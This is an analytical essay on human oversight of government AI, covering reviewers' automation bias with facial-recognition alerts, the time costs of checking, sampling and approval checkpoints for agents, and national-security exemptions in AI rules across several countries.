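On these numbers, the officers caught at most 53 per cent of the false alerts. They rejected 16 alerts and accepted at least 14 false ones, so they caught 16 of 30 if every rejection was right and the four people they didn't stop, despite judging the alerts credible, were correct matches. Any other assumption gives a lower figure. The sample is tiny, and the officers were using new equipment in busy streets. They weren't rubber-stamping the alerts, since they rejected more than a third of them, but they still missed about half of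 the false ones.

The software has improved much since then. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which is worrying, though ten cases are too few to measure a disparity precisely. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the system with volunteers, using a watchlist of 10,000 people and the recommended threshold. The system produced about one false alert for every 6,000 people who passed the camera and recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist who passed it. Officers who review alerts cannot catch the other 11 per cent, because the system produces no alert for them.

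A good test result for one facial recognition tool may not hold for another. In December 2025 the laboratory reported on a different tool, the software that British police use to search the national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches returned a false match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. Reviewers who had learned to trust the tool on white suspects would have been badly prepared for its higher error rates on Asian and Black suspects.

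None of these newer figures measures the officers' performance. When nearly every alert is correct, an officer who confirms them all will have an excellent record. The officer may also become less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The agency should still want the more accurate software, since ten false alerts do less harm than ten thousand. But as the software improves, the agency can learn less from ordinary operations about whether its reviewers are paying attention.

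### What might help reviewers

Giving reviewers more time ought to help, but these experiments can't show how much. Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds, but Horowitz and Kahn both hid more of the aircraft and varied the time limit in those rounds, so the increase can't be attributed to time alone. More time also wouldn't help someone who can't see the aircraft's tail. It is unclear whether officers would use extra minutes to check the passport or to look at the same two photographs for longer.

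The West Point result is encouraging about training, but it can't separate the effect of training from everything else about West Point. In the research Green cites, neither training nor instructions to verify eliminated automation bias. Practice with feedback on the agency's own system seems more promising than a general course, because it shows officers which mistakes the system makes and how often they miss them, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested.

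A reviewer has a better chance of catching an error with a fact the system hasn't used, such as a fingerprint or a passport stamp showing that the person was in another country on the day of the crime. Green and Chen's participants mostly reused facts that the model had already counted, and they did worse than the model. The interface could help by listing the facts the system has already used. The argument is logically strong, but to test it, researchers would have to give the extra facts to some reviewers and not others.

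Officers who record their own view before they see the output have something to compare it with. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and many still abandoned correct answers. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether deciding first helped. In Green and Chen's study, participants who said they made their own judgement and then took account of the score did no better than those who started from the score, but they had chosen their method rather than being assigned one. Deciding first could also entrench a wrong opinion, given how readily the Dutch officers accepted advice that agreed with them.

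Hiding the software's result from the reviewer is also awkward with a watchlist camera, because an officer who receives an alert already knows that the software has found a match. The agency would have to mix in pairs of faces that the software hadn't flagged and ask the officer to judge them all.

Explanations did not increase trust among the Dutch police. A Stanford analysis cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. A highlighted line in a warrant might meet these conditions, but a page of statistical weights would not.

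**Planted test cases.** Airports have long inserted images of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and see what they miss. An agency could do the same with false matches. The experiments above are in effect planted tests, since the researchers knew the right answers. Planting is the most direct way to measure detection. It is less certain to improve detection in this kind of work, because officers who expect a test may look harder or may learn to spot the fakes.

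A few planted cases are not enough to estimate an officer's detection rate precisely. An officer who catches eight out of ten could have a true rate of about 44 to 97 per cent. If a whole team catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent, provided the cases are roughly independent. Agencies should therefore use the results to judge the review arrangement, not to rank individual officers.

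Repeated exposure could change all of these results. Spatola, who studies how people use AI advice, reports that in his own experiments, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at spotting even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the concern is reasonable, and a twenty-minute test can't rule it out for an officer in the second year of the job. He recommends checking whether users can detect failures after working with a system for some time.

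These numbers do not readily apply to language models that summarise files. The aircraft task had three features to check and a right answer. No participant in any of these experiments had to notice that an acquittal was missing from a summary.

### Which policy conditions have evidence behind them

| Condition | Where policy asks for it | Evidence that it helps people catch errors |
|---|---|---|
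| Authority to override | EU AI Act, Canada | Necessary, but Spanish police and Kentucky judges used similar powers very differently |
| Training and competence | EU AI Act, OMB's memorandum | Suggestive: cadets did better than civilians, for reasons not yet clear |
| Awareness of automation bias | EU AI Act | Weak: the bias survives warnings |
| Ability to interpret the output | EU AI Act | Mixed: explanations help only in some conditions |
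| Two people confirm a face match | EU AI Act, with exceptions | Not tested in these studies; depends on how independent the two are |
| Evidence besides the match | Strict "lead only" rules | Good in principle, but not yet isolated in a trial |
| Records of overrides | Canada's 2024 draft | Don't show which errors reviewers accepted |

The law leaves open whether the two reviewers must judge independently, and the effect of the two-person rule can depend heavily on this. If each reviewer misses half of all false matches, as the London officers did at best, and they judge independently, together they will miss a quarter. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, they will still miss half. Even two careful reviewers may make the same mistake because they are looking at the same pair of lookalikes. A second reviewer who checked the passport without seeing the first verdict would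 probably add more than one who looked at the photographs again.

A border agency could resolve much of the uncertainty with a trial on its own equipment. Volunteers would pass the camera during ordinary shifts. Some would be on a test watchlist, and others would only resemble someone on it. The agency would randomly assign shifts to one of four arrangements: the current procedure, having officers judge the faces before learning what the software had flagged, having them check a fact that the software hadn't used, or the second and third together. For each ethnic group, it would count the false matches that officers caught and the correct matches they rejected.

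The agency would need about 170 planted false matches for each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 65 per cent in the share that officers catch. In practice it would need more, because some officers are consistently better than others. It would also have to run the trial twice, once when the camera was new and once after officers had worked with it for several months. A separate comparison could give half of the officers practice with feedback before they started. If officers in the best arrangement still let through a third of the false matches, the agency would know roughly how many innocent travellers would be sent for interview, and could decide whether to raise the threshold, add another check or switch the camera off.

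## What does oversight cost in time and output?

Every extra check takes staff time, and governments adopt AI largely to save it. The *State of digital government review* (2025), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that fully digitising public services could bring savings and productivity gains of over £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 per cent of public spending. Most of that would come from reducing manual work, so the actual figure depends on how much manual work remains once staff have to check the software's output.

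### How Britain arrived at £45 billion

In *Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, DSIT attributed £36 billion of the government's £45 billion savings target to automating routine tasks, £6 billion to reducing fraud and £4 billion to moving services online. (The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.) According to a minister's note described in Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials scaled up an analysis of central government, the health service and the police to the whole public sector. They treated £36 billion as the cautious figure for automation and £72 billion as the upper limit, and set no date for reaching either.

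Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". The Treasury left the figure out of its 2025 Spending Review. Asked why, Jones (2025), then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, replied in *Public Sector* that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits.

Neither the written answer nor the note, as Computer Weekly describes it, mentions a deduction for review time. The UK government's later *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) does not include one either. It tells departments to identify the tasks that AI will affect, estimate how long staff now spend on them, and value the time saved at average salaries. A department could still allow for review time through the tests of key assumptions that the framework calls for, such as assuming that a tool cuts the time for a task by 15 per cent instead of 30. If checking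 used up a quarter of the time that automation saved, the £36 billion would fall to £27 billion.

Officials also counted work as automatable without testing whether AI could do it. They classed 62 per cent of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior civil servants, as routine, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. The department's methodology note, quoted by the technology news site Verdict, states that the analysis "does not assess the current feasibility" of automating those tasks with existing AI.

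Most of the estimated gain from AI in the Civil Service is staff time rather than lower costs. The 2026 framework puts the potential gain at £6.3 billion a year, made up of £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in the value of staff time. It equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make an hour worth £1,000, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

The best-known evidence from actual use is a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, presumed in a letter to the Cabinet Office that staff had reported these savings themselves, and asked whether the government had counted associated costs such as licences and training (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). If staff did report their own savings, they may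 have differed in whether they subtracted the time they spent correcting drafts.

Brief checks add up to a lot of staff time across a government. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), a paper with authors at the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, estimates that British central government handles about 143 million complex, repetitive transactions with the public each year. Checking each one for a minute would take about 2.4 million hours, roughly what 1,500 people work in a year.

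Few governments collect the data needed to tell whether human checking cancels out the savings from AI. In the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), only 10 of 36 countries reported measuring the impact of any of their AI uses, although half said evidence of potential savings informed their decisions to adopt AI.

### The watchlist camera with one reviewer and two

The cost is easiest to see with numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented. A border agency's camera scans 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to people on the watchlist. The system flags 90 of them, misses ten, and wrongly flags about 100 other people. An officer needs three minutes to review each of the 190 alerts. Each officer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the false alerts and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones. (The 20 per cent is generous compared with the officers in London's early trials,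 who missed about half.)

| Arrangement | Review time | Wrongful stops | Correct stops | Share of stops that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, every alert leads to a stop | None | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| One reviewer | 9.5 hours | 20 | About 86 | 19% |
| Two independent reviewers who must agree | 19 hours | 4 | About 81 | 5% |
| Two reviewers whose errors coincide | 19 hours | 20 | About 86 | 19% |

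The first reviewer prevents 80 wrongful stops and spends about seven minutes for each one prevented. An independent second reviewer prevents another 16, at about 36 minutes each, but also lets four more wanted people through. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends partly on who is on the list. An agency looking for people with unpaid fines could easily accept missing four more of them, but one looking for armed suspects might not.

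If the two officers make the same mistakes, the second adds 9.5 hours of labour but no protection. In real pairs, the officers' mistakes will overlap only partly, so an agency that follows the EU's two-person rule can't know how much protection the second officer adds until it measures that overlap.

The agency could save time by sending the second officer only the alerts that the first has confirmed. That would be about 106 alerts, and it would cut the total time from 19 hours to just under 15. In theory the results would be the same, but the second officer would know that a colleague had already confirmed every match, so the two judgements would probably stop being independent.

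A manager could also save time by halving the three minutes. Spatola argues that time shortages and productivity targets lead staff to accept the system's output routinely instead of scrutinising it, because questioning it is more trouble than it seems to be worth. The agency's accounts would immediately show the hours saved but might never record the extra wrongful stops.

Even so, full review takes little time compared with what the camera saves. Officers have 190 comparisons to check. Without the camera, spending three seconds on each of the million faces would take them about 833 hours, and they could hardly remember the whole watchlist.

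### When checking takes as long as doing the work

A language model that summarises case files doesn't narrow down the work in this way, because a thousand files produce a thousand summaries and any of them could be wrong. Relins and Birks's dilemma applies here: if a reviewer has to redo the analysis to find an error, general-purpose AI saves work only to the extent that people relax their oversight.

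The argument can be written as a formula:

time saved per file = h − p − (s × c)

Here h is the time an analyst takes to do the work by hand, p is the time it takes to produce and read the AI's version, s is the share of files that someone checks fully, and c is the time a full check takes. Relins and Birks in effect claim that a full check takes about as long as doing the work by hand (c ≈ h).

Suppose a file takes 60 minutes to process by hand, five minutes with AI, and another 60 minutes to check in full. Checking every file then adds five minutes per file compared with doing the work by hand. Checking half of them saves an average of 25 minutes per file, and checking none saves 55. With checks that long, the saving rises only as the agency checks a smaller share of files, as Relins and Birks say. But if a full check takes 15 minutes, the agency can check every file and still save 40 minutes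 on each.

Some work takes much less time to check than to do. A supervisor can confirm that a proposed rota fills every shift much faster than she could draw it up. South Korea uses AI to draft requests for proposals, the documents that invite companies to bid for government contracts. The OECD reports that the system cut preparation time by 70 per cent and that 99.9 per cent of the documents complied with procurement rules. Officials can check compliance against a list of rules, so AI might save time on this task without weakening oversight. It is unclear how much review time the 70 per cent figure includes, and a document can comply with the rules and still specify the wrong equipment.

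A quick check confirms only the property it measures, and Relins and Birks give good evidence that this is not enough. They cite research by Rein on computer code, which programmers can check automatically by running tests. Much of the AI-written code that passed its tests was still unfit for use.

A clear, confident summary may need as careful a check as a confused one. Relins and Birks cite a study of 19 language models with nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A reviewer with a pile of summaries might reasonably read the confused ones closely and skim the clear ones, but that shortcut risks missing errors in the well-written summaries.

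The dilemma holds best for open-ended analysis, where the value lies in deciding what matters in a file. Relins and Birks apply it to "many of the tasks" proposed for general-purpose AI, not all. They also want agencies to prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the data to build it exist. Following that advice would often reduce review time, because the reviewer already knows the tool's error rate.

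### Checking a sample

An agency can lower s and still maintain oversight by choosing files at random, having analysts do them by hand without seeing the AI's version, and comparing the results.

Suppose software renews 10,000 permits and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Checking every renewal at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours. A random sample of 300 would take 30 hours and have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If the checkers found three errors, they could conclude that the true error rate was probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish a tolerable system from a very bad one.

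Reviewing the sample would correct only about three of the 100 wrong decisions. The other 97 people would have to notice the mistake and complain. Sampling therefore gives people control over the system, by showing managers how it performs, but it doesn't protect each applicant. This may be a fair trade-off for permits that staff can quickly reinstate, but it is a poor one for deportations.

Random samples are also bad at finding rare errors. The watchlist camera misses ten people among roughly a million unflagged faces. A random check of 10,000 of those faces would have about a one in ten chance of including any of the ten. The agency would learn more by putting volunteers on a test watchlist and sending them past the camera.

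For summaries, Relins and Birks would raise two further problems. Analysts have no agreed standard for judging whether a summary is good enough, so two checkers might score the same one differently. And an assessment of bias applies only to the version of the model that was tested, which the supplier may later change. An agency could partly address the first problem by counting specific faults, such as missing acquittals, instead of giving general marks. Because of the second, it would need to start a new sample after every significant update, and the business case should include that recurring cost.

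### Review by exception and by risk level

An agency can review the cases that software marks as unusual instead of choosing cases at random. Brazil's Alice system screens public procurement for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, about one for every 940, according to the OECD. It also cut the time for processing an audit from 400 days to eight. No audit office could examine every purchase, so without Alice there would realistically be less scrutiny.

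Under review by exception, staff don't see the cases that the software classifies as normal. A fraud of a kind that Alice can't recognise produces no alert, and the auditors' success with the 203 cases doesn't show whether any such frauds were missed. Sending only "uncertain" cases to staff has the same weakness, because a system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. It is sensible to check a small random sample of the unmarked cases as well, though this will rarely catch a very unusual fraud.

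Reviewing according to risk, as Canada does, concentrates staff time on decisions that could do serious harm. It gives up individual checks on lower-risk decisions and depends on someone predicting how people will use an output, which Relins and Birks doubt is possible. A supervisor could rely on a summary of an incident report, which seems like an administrative convenience, when deciding whether to escalate concerns about a child. They also warn that many minor uses can together change what a police force knows about its area, even if no single use is important enough to attract scrutiny.

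One proposal is to treat all of policing as high-stakes. That would avoid arguments about thresholds, but it would also require the same care for a canteen rota as for an arrest. Agencies could instead set the level of oversight according to the decision being made. A summary used only for filing would need no check, but a supervisor would have to open the original report before acting on the summary. Staff would then spend time checking only the files they act on.

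### The cost of being able to stop

The power to stop the system takes no staff time until someone uses it. However, it does not protect people from errors that occur before someone notices a fault, and it works only if the agency can carry on without the software.

Public bodies are often badly prepared for a system to stop working. DSIT found that many systems lacked adequate plans for managing incidents. In 2024, outages often forced health service staff back to paper, and a failure of the border e-gates caused delays at airports. An officer who suspects that a watchlist camera is malfunctioning will hesitate to switch it off if doing so would cause a four-hour queue.

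Cost savings make it harder for an agency to keep a usable power to stop an AI system. To turn saved time into money, the agency usually has to employ fewer people, and it often loses those who could have done the work by hand. To keep that power usable, it has to retain some spare staff, let them practise, and subtract their salaries from the expected savings.

### Approval points for AI agents

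AI agents carry out many steps in a row, so requiring a person to approve each one soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent takes 12 steps on each of 1,000 benefit claims and proposes to suspend payment on 100 of them. A reviewer would need 200 hours to approve every step at one minute each, but just over eight hours to approve only the suspensions at five minutes each.

Singapore recommends the second approach in a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed and the government launched in January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should first limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, then define significant checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. IMDA gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples,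 and wants organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight still works.

Limits set in advance are an efficient form of oversight because they take no time per case. For example, an AI agent without access to the payment system can't suspend a payment, even if it misreads a file.

When officers review an agent's work only at checkpoints, they don't check the steps in between, where the mistake may lie. The agent might send a letter to a claimant's old address, record that she didn't reply, and then ask an officer to approve a suspension for failure to respond. The officer would see an accurate record that she hadn't replied. The officer could catch the error only if the approval screen showed which address the agent used and whether the file contained a newer one. A rule requiring approval for irreversible actions wouldn't catch the earlier steps either, because each was reversible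 when the agent took it.

A later version of the framework acknowledges that people can't continuously review every workflow at scale, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. It adds human approval for outlier behaviour and warns about alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get too many requests. The outlier rule would help if an agent suddenly suspended 50 claims in an hour, but not if it used the wrong address on every claim from the first day, because the error would look normal. The framework also suggests human override rates as an audit indicator, but these don't show how many errors officers approved.

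### When delay costs lives

Police and security officials can object that these calculations treat time only as labour. A traveller who walks 80 metres a minute will be 240 metres away by the end of a three-minute review, perhaps outside the terminal. If he is carrying a bomb, the delay could do far more harm than 20 wrongful stops. Review also loses some correct matches, four or five with one officer in the example and about nine with two. Backlogs can be dangerous in offices too. A child-protection referral can't help a child until someone opens it, so a tool that sorts the pile today may be safer than a careful reader who reaches it next week.

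The objection is serious, and for some decisions, such as the missile battery's, no approval would be quick enough. But it supports a narrower conclusion than its advocates may want.

Unreviewed alerts also take up officers' time. If each wrongful stop occupies a patrol for 20 minutes, the 100 false alerts in the example would take up about 33 hours without review. With one reviewer, the 20 remaining wrongful stops and the review itself would take about 16 hours. With two reviewers, the total would be about 20 hours. One reviewer therefore leaves patrols freer to respond to a real threat than no review would. Adding a second reviewer increases the total time, so the case for it has to rest on protecting travellers.

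Much of the delay may also come from understaffing. An officer who needs three minutes per alert can handle 20 an hour. If 19 arrive at random in a typical hour, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of about 28 minutes before the officer looks at an alert. If ten arrive, the average wait is a minute and a half. An agency with the longer wait should add a second officer to share the alerts before it considers abolishing the check.

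An agency can often act provisionally while someone checks. The gate can stay closed for three minutes, or a patrol can walk towards the traveller and wait for the officer's decision before stopping him. EU law similarly lets police start an urgent live search and seek authorisation within 24 hours. Provisional action is much less suitable when the first step is dangerous, such as sending armed officers into someone's home.

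An agency that says it can't accept the delay from human review could test the claim by logging when each alert arrived, when an officer opened it and decided, and whether the person had gone by then. The agency would need more reviewers if wanted people mostly got away while their alerts sat unopened, but should keep the gate closed during review if they got away in the three minutes that review takes.

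## Should national security bodies be exempt?

Security agencies often ask for more than a faster check. They argue that civil rules on AI, including the duty of human oversight, shouldn't govern them in the first place, and most lawmakers have at least partly agreed. The concessions take four forms:

- **Full exclusion:** the agency owes nothing under the instrument.
- **Optional application:** the agency or its government may follow the rules but doesn't have to.
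- **Waiver:** the rules stay in force, but an official can lift one of them for a particular system.
- **Secret reporting:** the agency must follow the rules, but only officials with clearance see the evidence that it does.

### What each instrument leaves out

| Instrument | Defence | Intelligence and other national security work | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Outside the Act if the purpose is exclusively military or defence | Outside the Act if the purpose is exclusively national security | Full exclusion |
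| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Outside the treaty | A state may leave it out, but must still respect international law and democratic institutions | Full exclusion for defence, optional for national security |
| Canada's directive | Covers only administrative decisions and related assessments, so military operations fall outside | Analysis that feeds no such decision falls outside | Limit of subject |
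| OMB's memorandum M-25-21 | Doesn't cover national security systems; the Defense Department needn't publish an inventory | Doesn't cover national security systems; for other AI, intelligence agencies may choose whether to apply the high-impact safeguards | Exclusion and optional application, with waivers for other agencies |
| Australia's policy | Defence may adopt parts of it voluntarily | Intelligence agencies may adopt parts of it voluntarily | Optional application |
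| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Outside the Act if the AI serves only defence | Outside the Act if the AI serves only national security | Full exclusion |

The EU exclusion, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. A private company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service is therefore outside the Act too. The Act does cover police and border agencies, but they register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

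Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a blanket exemption. That description is fair, since a state may use the clause to exclude all its national security activities from the convention. The clause does require those activities to comply with international law, but a state that excludes them presumably won't have to report on them to the other parties.

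The waiver in OMB's memorandum is narrower than an exclusion. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for one system after a written risk assessment finds that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it each year. The agency must normally publish a summary, so outsiders can learn that the safeguard is missing, which isn't possible with an exclusion.

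### The case for exemption

Secrecy is the most familiar reason for an exemption. If a public register showed that an intelligence service used facial recognition at a certain port, the people it was looking for would use another port. An explanation of why the software flagged someone could also reveal an informant.

The American government puts more weight on speed and command. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors developed their own. He described public trust in the armed forces as rooted in "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out the mission. On this view, the country already has a way to hold commanders responsible, and an outside regulator would interfere with it.

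European governments base their case for exemption on the EU treaties, under which national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces a further reason for excluding military AI, which is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for it.

Supporters also argue that exempt agencies still work under rules. OMB points out that other policies govern national security systems, including the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy and ethical principles for the intelligence agencies.

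These arguments justify only a partial exemption. Secrecy is a good reason to keep test results from the public, but a tester with clearance could still measure how often analysts miss a false match. Some decisions are too urgent to wait for approval, but tests could still be run months earlier. The chain of command identifies who must answer for a mistake, but that person may not know how often the system makes one. National competence means the EU should leave the matter to its member states, which could impose equivalent duties themselves.

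### The case against

Before states had finished the convention, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) argued that human rights treaties already allow for national security. These treaties let a state restrict certain rights if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. An agency that restricts a right has to justify doing so, and a court can reject the justification, but an agency exempt from the convention doesn't have to justify anything under it.

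Exemption also reverses the principle that oversight should increase with the stakes. A Canadian department that uses software to rank benefit claims must publish an impact assessment, but an intelligence service that uses software to label someone a suspected terrorist may publish nothing, even though that person could lose a visa, a job or their freedom as a result. *Cop out*, a critique of the EU's security exemptions by the civil liberties group Statewatch, warns that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity". Outsiders can't check for this if they don't know the system exists.

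An agency that publishes fewer conditions on its use of AI may still be tightly constrained, because its classified rules could be stricter than public ones. People outside the agency can't check those rules, so it needs some other way to show that they work.

People affected by a security body's use of AI have some recourse, but it is limited. In Britain, people who merely suspect that an intelligence service has spied on them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. If they lose, the tribunal tells them only that it made no determination in their favour. Someone whom software had confused with another person might never learn that there was a match to dispute.

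### What applies instead

Human rights law still binds intelligence services in Europe. In a 2021 judgment on British bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights called for "end-to-end safeguards", including independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. Britain requires a minister and a judicial commissioner to approve the most intrusive warrants, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how agencies use them. In the Netherlands, one committee checks the use of certain powers in advance and another reviews the services' work.

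These controls are stronger than anything in Australia's AI policy, but they were mostly designed for data collection. A commissioner could approve the interception of a thousand phone calls without learning that a language model will choose which twenty an analyst hears. To oversee the AI, the commissioner would also have to ask how the model chooses and whether anyone listens to a sample of the calls it leaves out.

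In an October 2025 notice, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI for national security. By law, NSIRA can see everything the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences. It can recommend changes but can't order them.

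The review extends well beyond the spy agencies. According to the Canadian broadcaster CJME, the letter also went to the heads of the Food Inspection Agency, the Nuclear Safety Commission and the Public Health Agency. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police responded that it embraces independent examination, which is easy for a police force to say before there are any findings.

Even AI tools that sound minor could introduce serious errors. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned a pilot in early 2026 of AI for transcribing audio and translating documents, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). An analyst who doesn't speak the language can't check a translation, and one wrong word in an intercepted call could make a joke read as a threat. A reviewer with access to the recordings could have a linguist retranslate a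 sample.

### The American framework of 2024

In October 2024 the Biden administration published the most detailed public rules that any government had yet set for AI in intelligence and defence. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered the national security systems that OMB's rules leave out. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

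- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning to the reader;
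- remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The last four require different amounts of human oversight. A person had to make the immigration decision, while the intelligence report only needed a label.

A second group of uses was presumed to be high-impact, including real-time identification from biometrics alone and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. For these uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train operators on its likely failures, counter automation bias and establish who was accountable. They could use the AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

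Chief AI officers could waive these safeguards, but not the prohibitions, for up to a year at a time. They had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. The adviser also received each agency's inventory of high-impact uses, while the public was to get a yearly count of waivers.

The framework did little for people outside government. It created no rights enforceable in court. It called for federal employees to have a way, where practicable, to dispute decisions informed by AI, but offered no equivalent to people whom AI had helped classify as terrorists.

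President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that had ordered the framework, "and associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly covers it, so agencies should no longer treat the 2024 rules as binding. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

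Officials had 90 days, until early September, to issue a classified annex and a replacement policy as consistent with OMB's civil rules as they consider appropriate. No replacement policy appears to have become public. In the meantime, the memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It bars unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. It has no public list of high-impact uses and doesn't require anyone to count waivers.

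The American privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum replaces the framework with nothing comparable. But in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. Both readings have some merit. The memorandum orders new testing methods and a yearly review of the directive on autonomous weapons, but a person on a watchlist can't see whether these measures protect them.

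### A waiver that reaches prohibitions

The Department of Homeland Security has its own AI directive, which also covers its intelligence offices and national security systems. A revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the department's prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. The department kept its ban on arrests and searches based solely on AI output, but the officer can now waive that ban too.

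In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objects that the directive requires no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date.

For ordinary high-impact systems, OMB's memorandum supplies some of what Bowman finds missing, because waiving its safeguards still requires a yearly certification and normally a public summary. His objection is much stronger for prohibitions that exist only in the department's own directive, such as the one on improper large-scale monitoring. In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency told FedScoop that it would assess whether any AI in the contract complied with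 the directive. If the chief AI officer waived the prohibition instead, the directive would not require the department to announce the waiver.

### When police and an intelligence service share a system

Suppose a European police force and an intelligence service buy one face-matching system for a ferry port, and both add photographs to its watchlist. Because the system doesn't serve national security exclusively, the provider can't rely on the EU AI Act's national security exclusion and must build in the means of oversight that Article 14 requires. Under recital 24, however, the service's own use for national security remains outside the Act. The police therefore have oversight duties when the system alerts them to a burglar, but the service has none under the Act when an alert leads it to follow a suspected spy.

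The exemption is harder to apply when a security service asks police to stop someone on its part of a shared list. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are difficult to separate, and that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with EU case law. In a 2020 case brought by Privacy International, the Court of Justice held that a national security purpose doesn't by itself make EU law inapplicable. Police would therefore be unwise to assume that the service's request exempts them.

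Even if the Act applies, the officer at the port can compare the faces, but the reason for the listing may be secret, so the officer can't tell whether a correctly identified man was wrongly listed. Someone at the service who can read the file should confirm the listing before police act.

The service could also run the search itself and pass on only a name. The police would take this for ordinary intelligence and wouldn't know to look for evidence beyond the face match. A label like the one in the 2024 American framework would warn them that the name came from software, without having to reveal the camera or the source.

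American rules would divide the shared system differently. OMB's exclusion depends on whether the AI is being used as part of a national security system, so connecting a police tool to a classified network could exempt it from the civil rules. The police might then make the same arrests with fewer public safeguards. Homeland Security's own directive would still apply within the department, which makes the directive's waiver clause more important.

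### What agencies could disclose

According to CJME, Canada's National Security Transparency Advisory Group, a federal advisory body, called on security agencies in 2024 to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they use and plan to use. These descriptions would show which systems exist, but not whether anyone catches their errors. The waiver count in the 2024 American framework was similarly limited, since a total of twelve could represent twelve postponed training courses or twelve untested systems for identifying suspects.

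An oversight body with full access could publish more useful figures each year without naming a system or a place:

- how many high-impact uses there were, by broad type, and how many the body inspected;
- how many waivers officials requested, granted and refused, and which rule each one lifted;
- what share of planted false matches staff caught, and what share of correct ones they rejected;
- how many people an agency acted against because of an output that proved wrong, and how long it took to correct the record;
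- how many changes the body recommended, and how many the agency made.

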